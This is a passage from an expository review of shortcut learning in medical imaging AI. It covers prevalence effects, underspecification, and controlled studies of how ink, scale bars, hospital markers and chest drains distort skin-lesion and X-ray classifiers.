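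Choosing which images to keep can create an association that didn't exist among the patients. Suppose doctors put rulers beside half of all lesions, whatever the diagnosis. An archive keeps every photograph of a malignant lesion but accepts one of a benign lesion only if it includes a ruler for scale. In the archive, half the malignant lesions and all the benign ones have rulers, so a network would learn to treat a ruler as a sign that a lesion is benign. Castro and colleagues warn of this effect in curated benchmark collections, where both the image and the diagnosis can influence which cases are included.

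### The effect of prevalence

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, as in the comparison of the Queensland and Vienna image series. Prevalence also changes what a negative result means. For example, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients in each of two settings.

| | Specialist clinic, 40% have the disease | Screening, 2% have the disease |
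|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 380 of 400 | 19 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 120 of 600 | 196 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 380 of 500 (76%) | 19 of 215 (9%) |
| Cleared patients who are healthy | 480 of 500 (96%) | 784 of 785 (99.9%) |

In the specialist clinic, three out of four flagged patients have the disease, compared with about one in eleven in the screening programme. A negative result is more reassuring in screening, mostly because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

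The scores also need correcting. If a score of 60% was accurate in the specialist clinic, where prevalence was 40%, the same image has a 4.4% probability of disease in the screening programme, where prevalence is 2%. The odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.40/0.60), or about 0.046. A clinic that knows its own prevalence can make this correction without retraining the classifier.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that when prevalence shifts went uncorrected, scores became poorly calibrated, thresholds led to worse decisions, and performance figures from development no longer applied. In its example, sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90% while the share of cases with the disease falls from 50% to 10%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score on which 1 is perfect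 and 0 is chance, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that compared only those two coefficients might wrongly conclude that the classifier had become worse at reading images.

The arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. But screening finds disease earlier, when the signs are fainter, so sensitivity may fall along with prevalence.

### Models that tie on the internal test and differ elsewhere

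A network has to use the rulers as a misleading cue to do best on the internal test, so every network that the developers train on those photographs should have much the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. The random seed, the number that determines the network's random starting values, may affect which of these models the developers get.

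An epidemic model illustrates this. Early in an epidemic, case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.30 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.20 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a *D* of 4. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, so we can't tell from those data which is right, but they predict very different epidemics. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

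The researchers then looked for the same problem in neural networks by training identical copies with different random seeds. Fifty copies of a standard network for classifying everyday photographs had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

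For the retinal experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using photographs from the United States and India. The copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 images from the usual sources and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUCs varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the increase (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could have received either copy, because the internal test would not have revealed the difference.

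The skin experiment used ten copies of the network from *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*. D'Amour and colleagues compared the copies' accuracy within groups of Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to sun that often serves as a rough label for skin tone. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, so some copies would have looked less fair than others despite identical training. But accuracy in small groups also varies more by chance, and after a check for this, only type IV still stood out (*p* = 0.03, 798 images). Chance could explain the variation in types II, III and V. With four groups tested, the probability of getting at least one result that low by luck is about 11%, and D'Amour and colleagues call the findings exploratory. The retinal result is stronger, though it rests on a single unfamiliar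 camera.

Because of underspecification, a hospital's external validation of a network may not apply after developers retrain it. Even if they use the same training data, the new version may behave differently on the hospital's images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend three kinds of stress test: comparing results across subgroups, testing on data that differ in a known way, and changing one feature of an image, such as the ruler, to see whether the output changes. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, notes that researchers have since used such tests in medical imaging and other clinical prediction.

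### When a cue from outside the lesion is legitimate

Doctors also use information that is not itself a sign of disease, such as age, family history and sunburn. In Han and colleagues' 2020 study, the physicians who had this kind of information did far better than dermatologists who had only photographs. It would be odd to forbid a classifier from using it too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people also rely on context to recognise objects, but that losing it affects them much less than it affects classifiers.

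Networks can pick up some of this context from the image alone. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained networks to identify patients' characteristics from medical images. The AUC was at least 0.98 for telling men from women on chest X-rays, 0.89 for telling lighter from darker skin types in skin photographs, and only 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs.

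Jones and Glocker also give a mathematical argument against removing such information by default. If the patients in the clinic resemble those in the training data, preventing a model from using a characteristic that helps to predict the label can only make its predictions worse. Removing the information makes sense when its association with the label is spurious and likely to disappear in use. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that where groups differ for biological reasons, it may sometimes even be right for developers to encourage a model to use the difference.

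The same difference between groups in the data can have an innocent or an unfair cause. For example, a disease may be more common in one group's records because of biology, or because that group has worse access to care. The training data alone cannot show which cause is responsible, and *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) concludes that someone who knows the medical field has to examine the cause of each difference.

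To imitate doctors missing a disease in one group of patients, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of that group's diseased patients as healthy, and repeated this for 11 combinations of image collection and patient characteristic. Where networks could not easily tell the groups apart, the false labels did no statistically significant damage, apparently because the network applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Where they could, the damage to the mislabelled group tended to be greater. Recognising a patient's group therefore helps a network when the groups really differ, but also lets it learn a hospital's mistakes about one of them.

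If a doctor uses a ruler when a mole has been growing, the ruler in the image carries real medical information, and in a clinic where every doctor has the same habit, the score of 60% is correct. But that information is the doctor's own suspicion, so a doctor who becomes more worried on seeing the high score has counted the same evidence twice. D'Amour and colleagues make a related point about the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the image doesn't show, so the most accurate model on stored images would have to use it. But if the classifier is meant to help decide which lesions are suspicious, doctors won't have drawn the ink yet when they use it.

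A patient's age, unlike a ruler or an ink mark, is known before anyone forms an opinion about the lesion and does not depend on who takes the photograph. But the risk at a given age can vary between populations, so a classifier that uses age still needs testing on the patients it will serve.

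## Experiments that add, remove or alter features of skin images

The size of the Stanford ruler effect is unknown, but researchers have measured similar effects by comparing two versions of an image that differ in one feature. A trained network normally gives the same score for the same pixels, so any change in the score must be due to that feature. An external validation, such as the test of Han's network on 100 cancers, rarely allows such a firm conclusion about cause, because several things change at once.

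The conclusion applies only to the network and images in the experiment. It does not show why the network responds to the feature or how often the feature appears in clinics.

### Surgical ink

Before removing a suspicious lesion, doctors often mark it with gentian violet, a purple dye. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device for the European market. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without the ink, then made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked images.

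| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The network flagged about 54% of the harmless moles when there was ink in the picture, compared with about 16% without it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for specificity do not overlap (76.0% to 89.8% without ink, 36.7% to 55.2% with it). The study provides little evidence about ink's effect on sensitivity, because the network had already flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink.

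The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Every lesion in the second set had ink, so most of the scores rose together and their order changed little. A clinic that marked every lesion could recover some of the lost specificity by raising the threshold, but if it marked only some lesions, a higher threshold could make the network miss unmarked melanomas.

The ink is by far the most likely cause of the 41 additional false alarms. The two photographs of each lesion probably also differed slightly in angle or lighting, but these accidental differences should raise some scores and lower others.

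The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the images that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have also removed other misleading features, or helped by making the lesion fill more of the frame.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas, which may have taught the network to associate ink with melanoma. That is plausible, but the paired photographs can't confirm it because they show only how the trained network behaves.

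### Scale bars

The closest controlled test of the ruler finding came from the same research group. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a product of the German company FotoFinder trained on more than 150,000 images. It again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas, probably the same lesions as in the ink study, since both papers give the same trial registration number. The researchers digitally added scale bars of different manufacturers, producing six image sets with a bar and one without. This comparison is cleaner than the one with ink because nobody had to take a second photograph and only the pixels under the bar changed.

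Without a bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars lowered the specificity to between 43.9% and 0%. The network flagged 13 of the 107 harmless moles without a bar, 60 with the mildest of these four bars and all 107 with the worst. Sensitivity did not exceed 95.7% with any of the bars, so the network still missed at least one melanoma with the bar that made it flag every mole.

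Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. The second bar must have changed the scores of some lesions much more than others, or pushed nearly all the scores so close to the maximum that they barely differed. Raising the threshold would not correct either problem.

The other two bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the network was responding to particular bar designs. A developer who had tested only one of the harmless designs would have concluded that scale bars were safe.

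The network may have learned to associate certain bars with melanoma, as the Stanford developers said theirs had done with rulers. Alternatively, those bar designs may have been rare or absent in the training images, so the network's response to them could be more or less arbitrary. All four large errors were towards melanoma, which fits a learned association somewhat better. Deciding between the two explanations would require counting the bars in the benign and malignant training images.

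Either way, the experiment makes the Stanford remark more plausible, because it shows that a small measuring aid can outweigh everything else in the image when a network classifies it. It doesn't show how large the Stanford effect was, because the Stanford classifier was a different network and a ruler held against the skin looks different from a bar printed over a dermoscopic image.

Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for a classifier unless specific countermeasures are in place. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that debiasing techniques notably reduced the influence of such artefacts on melanoma classifiers.

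### Blacking out the lesion

Researchers in Brazil took the opposite approach and removed the lesion itself. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They destroyed the medical information in steps:

1. They blacked out the inside of the lesion, leaving its outline and the surrounding skin.
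2. They covered the outline with a black rectangle, which removed the shape of the border.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, to hide the lesion's size. This covered about 70% of most images.

The researchers trained a standard network separately on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. The AUC fell as they removed more of the lesion, but even after the last step it was well above chance and higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in another study on 100 intact images. When the researchers blacked out the images completely, the AUC was 0.50, the value expected by chance.

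The comparison with dermatologists is less damning than it sounds, because they judged different images and had not been trained on the patterns of a particular archive. It is still striking that a network could do much better than chance without seeing any part of the lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues trained skin classifiers on images that showed only the area around the lesion. The experiment shows that this area contains information about the diagnosis, but not that ordinary classifiers ignore the lesion. A network trained on intact images may use a lot of that information or very little. To find out, researchers would have to train one and then change only the area around the lesion in the test images.

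Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the information came from artefacts of photography, such as dark corners, ink, gel bubbles, colour charts, rulers and hair, but they did not identify which ones mattered. Some of it may have come from the rectangles, because the researchers centred each one on its lesion and used a larger one where needed, which left traces of the lesion's size and position. The surrounding skin may also carry genuine information, such as signs of sun damage or the patient's age. Bissoto and colleagues consider it unlikely that anything medically meaningful was left, because the usual melanoma checklists could not be applied to the altered images, but dermatologists don't rely on those checklists alone.

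The researchers also trained networks on the ISIC images and tested them on the Atlas. Performance dropped, as expected with a different collection, but the networks again did better than chance with the lesion hidden. At least some of the information they used is therefore present in both collections. Bissoto and colleagues infer that the two collections may share a bias. Real differences in the surrounding skin would also carry over between collections, so this test doesn't separate the two explanations.

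A second set of experiments added medical information. For the ISIC images, the team had maps showing where five diagnostic structures, such as pigment networks and globules, appeared in the lesion. A network that received only these maps and the outline of the lesion did worse than one that received only the surrounding skin. Adding the maps to the full image did not improve results either.

Bissoto and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the dataset had not preserved correlations that exist in real patients. But the maps may simply have added little useful information. They gave the position of a structure but not whether it looked regular or irregular, which matters a great deal in diagnosing melanoma, and a network given the full image could already detect the structures without them.

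### Rotation, brightness and repeat photographs

Clinics can keep ink and scale bars out of their pictures, but they can't avoid variations in angle and lighting, which also affect classifiers' predictions. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) noted that the New York team had already changed the predictions of a dermatologist-level network by altering zoom, brightness and contrast or flipping the image. They set out to measure the problem systematically.

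Researchers built several classifiers to tell melanomas from moles. One test used 101 lesions that doctors had referred to dermatologists by photograph at the San Francisco Veterans Affairs Medical Center. The main classifier did about as well on these lesions as 14 American dermatologists. The researchers set its threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where its sensitivity matched the dermatologists'. They then rotated the images, flipped them horizontally, and changed the brightness and contrast.

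For 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%), at least one of these edits moved the score across the threshold. The share ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test collections. Real repeat photographs changed the answer more often. Of the 79 lesions photographed more than once in the same visit, 24 (30%) received conflicting answers, so at least one answer for each of those 24 was wrong.

Most of the changes in score were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. A change of that size is enough to reverse the decision for a lesion scored at 20% but not for one at 5% or 90%. Any classifier with a threshold will have some lesions close to it. The 15.8% includes every lesion for which at least one edit reversed the decision. The chance that a single edit reverses a decision is therefore lower, and the figure would rise if the researchers tried more edits.

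Differences between the photographs also partly explain the 30%. Doctors usually photograph a lesion from several angles and distances, and a close-up may show something that a wider view does not, so some change in the score is to be expected. But a doctor who receives "melanoma" for one picture and "mole" for the next cannot tell which to believe. The study has no comparable figure for dermatologists, because they saw only the one or two photographs that best represented each lesion.

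The researchers had already included rotated, brightened and otherwise altered copies of images in the training data, a routine measure meant to prevent this problem. They suggest it fell short because images can vary in infinitely many ways and training covers only some of them. Averaging the scores from several altered copies of a test image did not improve the AUC.

Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, found similar instability in three widely used network designs on two test sets. They trained the networks on dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. One test set contained images altered artificially, such as by rotation or zoom, and the other contained several real photographs of each lesion.

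The researchers also tried three remedies, which helped noticeably with the artificial changes but only slightly with the real photographs. Evidently, software edits poorly imitate the changes that occur when someone retakes a picture. A developer who tests only with edits will probably overestimate how stable a classifier is, and may be satisfied with a remedy that does little for patients.

Young and colleagues also checked whether their classifier's confidence scores could warn a doctor about doubtful cases. On the veterans' photographs, the scores implied that the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time, but it was right 77.2% of the time. The team had already corrected the classifier's calibration using other images.

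The researchers then gave the classifier 132 actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and 1,518 seborrheic keratoses, neither of which had appeared in its training. It could answer only "melanoma" or "mole", so it could not identify these lesions correctly. Its confidence that a lesion was a melanoma was about the same for these lesions as for real melanomas. The researchers had also trained versions that could decline to answer, but these were no more likely to decline on the unfamiliar diseases than on melanomas.

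The patients in this study were mostly older and white. The main test set had only 79 lesions, so the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 21% to 41%. Still, the problem appeared in all the test collections and in the other classifiers the team built, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one small sample.

### What heat maps can and cannot show

Heat maps seem to offer a quicker way to find out what a classifier uses. The simplest kind, which Winkler and colleagues used in the ink study, takes the gradient that drives training and applies it to the image instead of the network. For each pixel *i*, the program calculates how much the melanoma score *s* would change if the pixel's value *x* changed very slightly:

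*M*ᵢ = |∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The method then colours the pixels with the largest values to produce a map. In the ink study, these maps linked the ink to the false alarms, but they added little evidence because the paired photographs had already shown that scores rose when the ink was present.

Without such a comparison, a heat map can mislead in either direction. Suppose a network adds a fixed amount to the melanoma score whenever an image contains at least 50 purple pixels, and a photograph contains 500 purple pixels of ink. Slightly changing any one of them doesn't change the score, so the map will be blank over the ink, even though removing all of it would lower the score.

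A heat map that is bright over the lesion shows where the network is responding, but not why. The network could be responding to an irregular border, which is a sign of melanoma, or to the lesion's size in the frame, which depends on how close the camera was. Esteva and colleagues' nine heat maps were bright over the lesions, but could not have distinguished between these possibilities. They also could not have ruled out a response to rulers unless some of the nine photographs contained one.

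### Generated counterfactual images

The ink and scale bar experiments could only test features that somebody already suspected. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) looked for others in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*. They used generative models, which produce realistic images, to redraw a picture of a lesion in a way that still looked like skin but changed the classifier's output. These redrawn images are called counterfactuals. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described what had changed.

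The team applied the method to five classifiers, using dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs of melanomas and lesions that resemble them. Some features that changed the classifiers' answers were medically sound, notably the pattern of pigment within the lesion, which dermatologists also use. The answers also changed with features that were not medically sound, including the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the picture.

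Relying on colour balance is the clearer fault, because colour balance depends largely on the camera and the lamp. A clinic could change its patients' scores by replacing its equipment. Reliance on background texture is harder to judge, for the same reason as in the Brazilian experiment. Rough, sun-damaged skin is related to a patient's risk, but a network may be responding to blur or compression instead.

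The results of this method are less certain than those of the simpler experiments. A generator may darken the pigment and warm the background in the same picture, so the dermatologists have to judge which change is worth reporting. They also can't report changes too subtle to see. The results are best treated as a list of features that might influence the classifier. Researchers can check these by altering one feature at a time, which would be easy for colour balance.

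Nearly all of the networks in these studies were older, convolutional ones. Foundation models such as PanDerm were trained on far more varied images, which may make them more robust, but the chest X-ray classifier that Kina and Petersen built on a foundation model still relied on chest drains. The scale bar experiment would be an easy first test of the newer systems, since it needs only images of lesions with known diagnoses and a few bars to paste onto them.

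## Investigations of what X-ray classifiers had learned

The clearest evidence of shortcuts in the skin studies came from changing the images. X-ray researchers have more often controlled which patients and hospitals the test set includes. They have traced much of the accuracy of some classifiers for pneumonia, hip fractures, collapsed lungs and COVID-19 to shortcuts, though one hip-fracture network passed a check that another failed.

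### Networks that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. They kept 3,807 X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing.

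At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The program that labelled them from radiologists' reports also counted possible pneumonia as positive. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

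| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The odd figure is 0.931. The network trained on both hospitals scored much higher on the combined test than on either half of it, and within each hospital it was no better than a network trained there alone. It didn't need to be, because the hospital gave away most of the answers. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would be right whenever it compared a Mount Sinai pneumonia with an NIH X-ray without pneumonia. Counting half for pairs from the same hospital, its AUC would be

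0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tried this program and got 0.861.

A network that the researchers trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

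A network that can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from does not necessarily use that information to diagnose pneumonia. Networks can detect many things in medical images, including a patient's race, but Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models do not use everything they encode. To test whether the hospital influenced diagnoses, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the share of patients with pneumonia at 5% and varied only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

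When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, the AUC was 0.849 on the combined test and 0.683 in Indiana.

The rise on the combined test is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, but the evidence that this made them worse elsewhere is much weaker. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. The clearer harm is that this network's internal result would mislead a buyer. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonias, the network cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test, but only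 23% in Indiana.

Classifiers developed for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so a classifier could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images later.

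### COVID-19 datasets with one source for each answer

In some early COVID-19 datasets, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and images from websites, and its 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the left-or-right markers, would predict the label perfectly.

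The team also built a dataset with better-matched sources. Its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the positive images came from more hospitals and a different period. The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other, so drawing both groups from one region had not been enough to make the networks generalize.

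The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish images may have been harder to classify. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal lungs, while images that researchers choose for a scientific paper probably show obvious disease. The drop also remained when they used simpler networks.

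The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Heat maps often highlighted the markers and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive. These networks clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the markers and the borders. The team then edited some X-rays directly. In one pair, putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and putting the negative image's marker on the positive one divided the odds by about 280. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

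Some shortcuts would also work at a new hospital. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, and shoulder position differed between positive and negative images. Using such clues raises a network's score on an external test if they also go with the disease there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not measure that share directly, but inferred it from the half that disappeared and from shortcuts that could have contributed to the rest.

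More careful data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one type of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This result does not cover markers or positioning. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

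### Hip fractures in matched patients

Swapping markers works only for features that someone can cut out of an image. The model of scanner and the patient's age can each affect every pixel. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues dealt with this by choosing different patients for comparison.

One study used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. It also used records of the patients (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and of the hospital's procedures, such as which scanner took the X-ray and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A network given only the X-ray detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, while a model given only the procedural records reached 0.89. Adding the image to those records did not improve the result. The procedural records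 help predict fractures because staff send a patient with a suspected fracture through the hospital differently from one with a chronic ache.

The X-rays contained much of the same information. Networks could identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and priority orders less accurately (AUC 0.79). To test whether the fracture network depended on such clues, the researchers kept all 207 fracture X-rays in the test set and compared them with different selections of X-rays without fractures.

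| X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient characteristics | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient characteristics and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have done no better than chance. Matching did not alter the fracture images, so a network that had learned to detect fractures should still have ranked most of them above the images without fractures, even if similar patients are somewhat harder to tell apart.

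A hip fracture network built by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide passed the same kind of test. They had reported an AUC of 0.994, and it was still 0.99 when Badgeley's team matched the patients in that study. Badgeley's team had fewer characteristics to match on, so this check was less thorough. But the Adelaide network also had much better conditions for learning what a fracture looks like. It trained on more fractures with more reliable labels, and another program first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which the network then examined at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

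Badgeley and colleagues shrank each whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and condensed it into ten numbers so they could train many models quickly. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A thin crack in a bone would barely affect such a summary, and the training set contained only 572 fractures. The experiment shows that a network can reach a respectable AUC without detecting the disease, but not that fracture detectors generally work this way.

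The researchers also simulated a doctor who treats the network's score as independent of what is already known about the patient, and so counts some evidence twice. Patient characteristics alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Combining them with the score in this way gave 0.84, and a model that learned from the image and the characteristics together reached 0.86. Double counting therefore made the ranking of patients only slightly worse. It may have harmed calibration more, since counting evidence twice tends to make probabilities too extreme.

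### Beer, refried beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans, although nobody expects an X-ray to contain that information. The X-rays, over 25,000 of them according to Medical Economics, came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to a passage from the paper that Medical Independent (2025) quotes. These results show how little an AUC above chance proves. The figure for beer is close to the 0.75 that Zech's NIH network achieved for pneumonia at its own hospital.

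The networks were probably detecting real differences between the X-rays. Men's and women's knees differ, and beer drinking varies with sex. If women made up 75% of the people who avoid beer and 45% of those who drink it, a network that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.65. Differences in X-ray equipment could also contribute, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

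The network's AUC does not mean that beer leaves a mark on the knee, and nobody is likely to think it does. But many readers would accept the same AUC as a discovery if the network had predicted, say, a future heart attack. Heat maps would not have helped them see the error. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out that the heat maps for the bean predictions were spurious.

### Why a chest drain marks patients already in treatment

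A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, does most harm to the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have not yet been treated. In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors insert a drain to let the air out once they know it is there, so a drain in an X-ray normally means that someone has already made the diagnosis. Follow-up X-rays then add more images with drains to the hospital's archive. A collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated.

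Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the collapsed-lung X-rays showed one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

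Some of that gap may be due to the size of the pneumothorax, because doctors often leave a small one to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. The study cannot separate this explanation from the network's use of drains as a cue, though Kina and Petersen's later experiment showed that drains can distort a classifier's scores. An AUC of 0.77 also means that the network had learned something besides drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that such a network might wrongly clear patients in an emergency department because they did not yet have a drain.

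Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a category contains unlabelled subgroups that can affect how well a classifier performs. This can happen even when the classifier uses no shortcut. The Adelaide hip network that passed the matching test found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, too few to affect the overall figure much, but they are presumably the ones doctors would most like help with.

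The team also tried to find subgroups automatically. A program grouped the collapsed-lung X-rays by the values inside the network, without any information about drains. In the group with many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, versus 84% in the group with few. A person would still have to look at the groups to see what distinguished them. The method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups.

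### Which tests would expose the drain

A classifier's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of test. Suppose a program flags every X-ray that contains a drain and considers nothing else, and that drains appear in 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 10% of those without one.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Internal test | 0.85 |
| External test at a hospital that uses drains in the same way | 0.85 |
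| External test on new patients, none of whom has a drain | 0.50 |
| Collapsed lungs with a drain against all other X-rays | 0.95 |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain against all other X-rays | 0.45 |
| Only X-rays with a drain, or only those without | 0.50 |
| Matched test, with drains equally common in both groups | 0.50 |

An external test reveals the program's flaw only if the new patients differ in how often they have drains. Testing in Indiana showed that the result in Zech's study was inflated, because identifying the hospital doesn't help a program when all the X-rays come from one source. An external test can also reveal a problem that nobody suspected, although it doesn't identify the cause.

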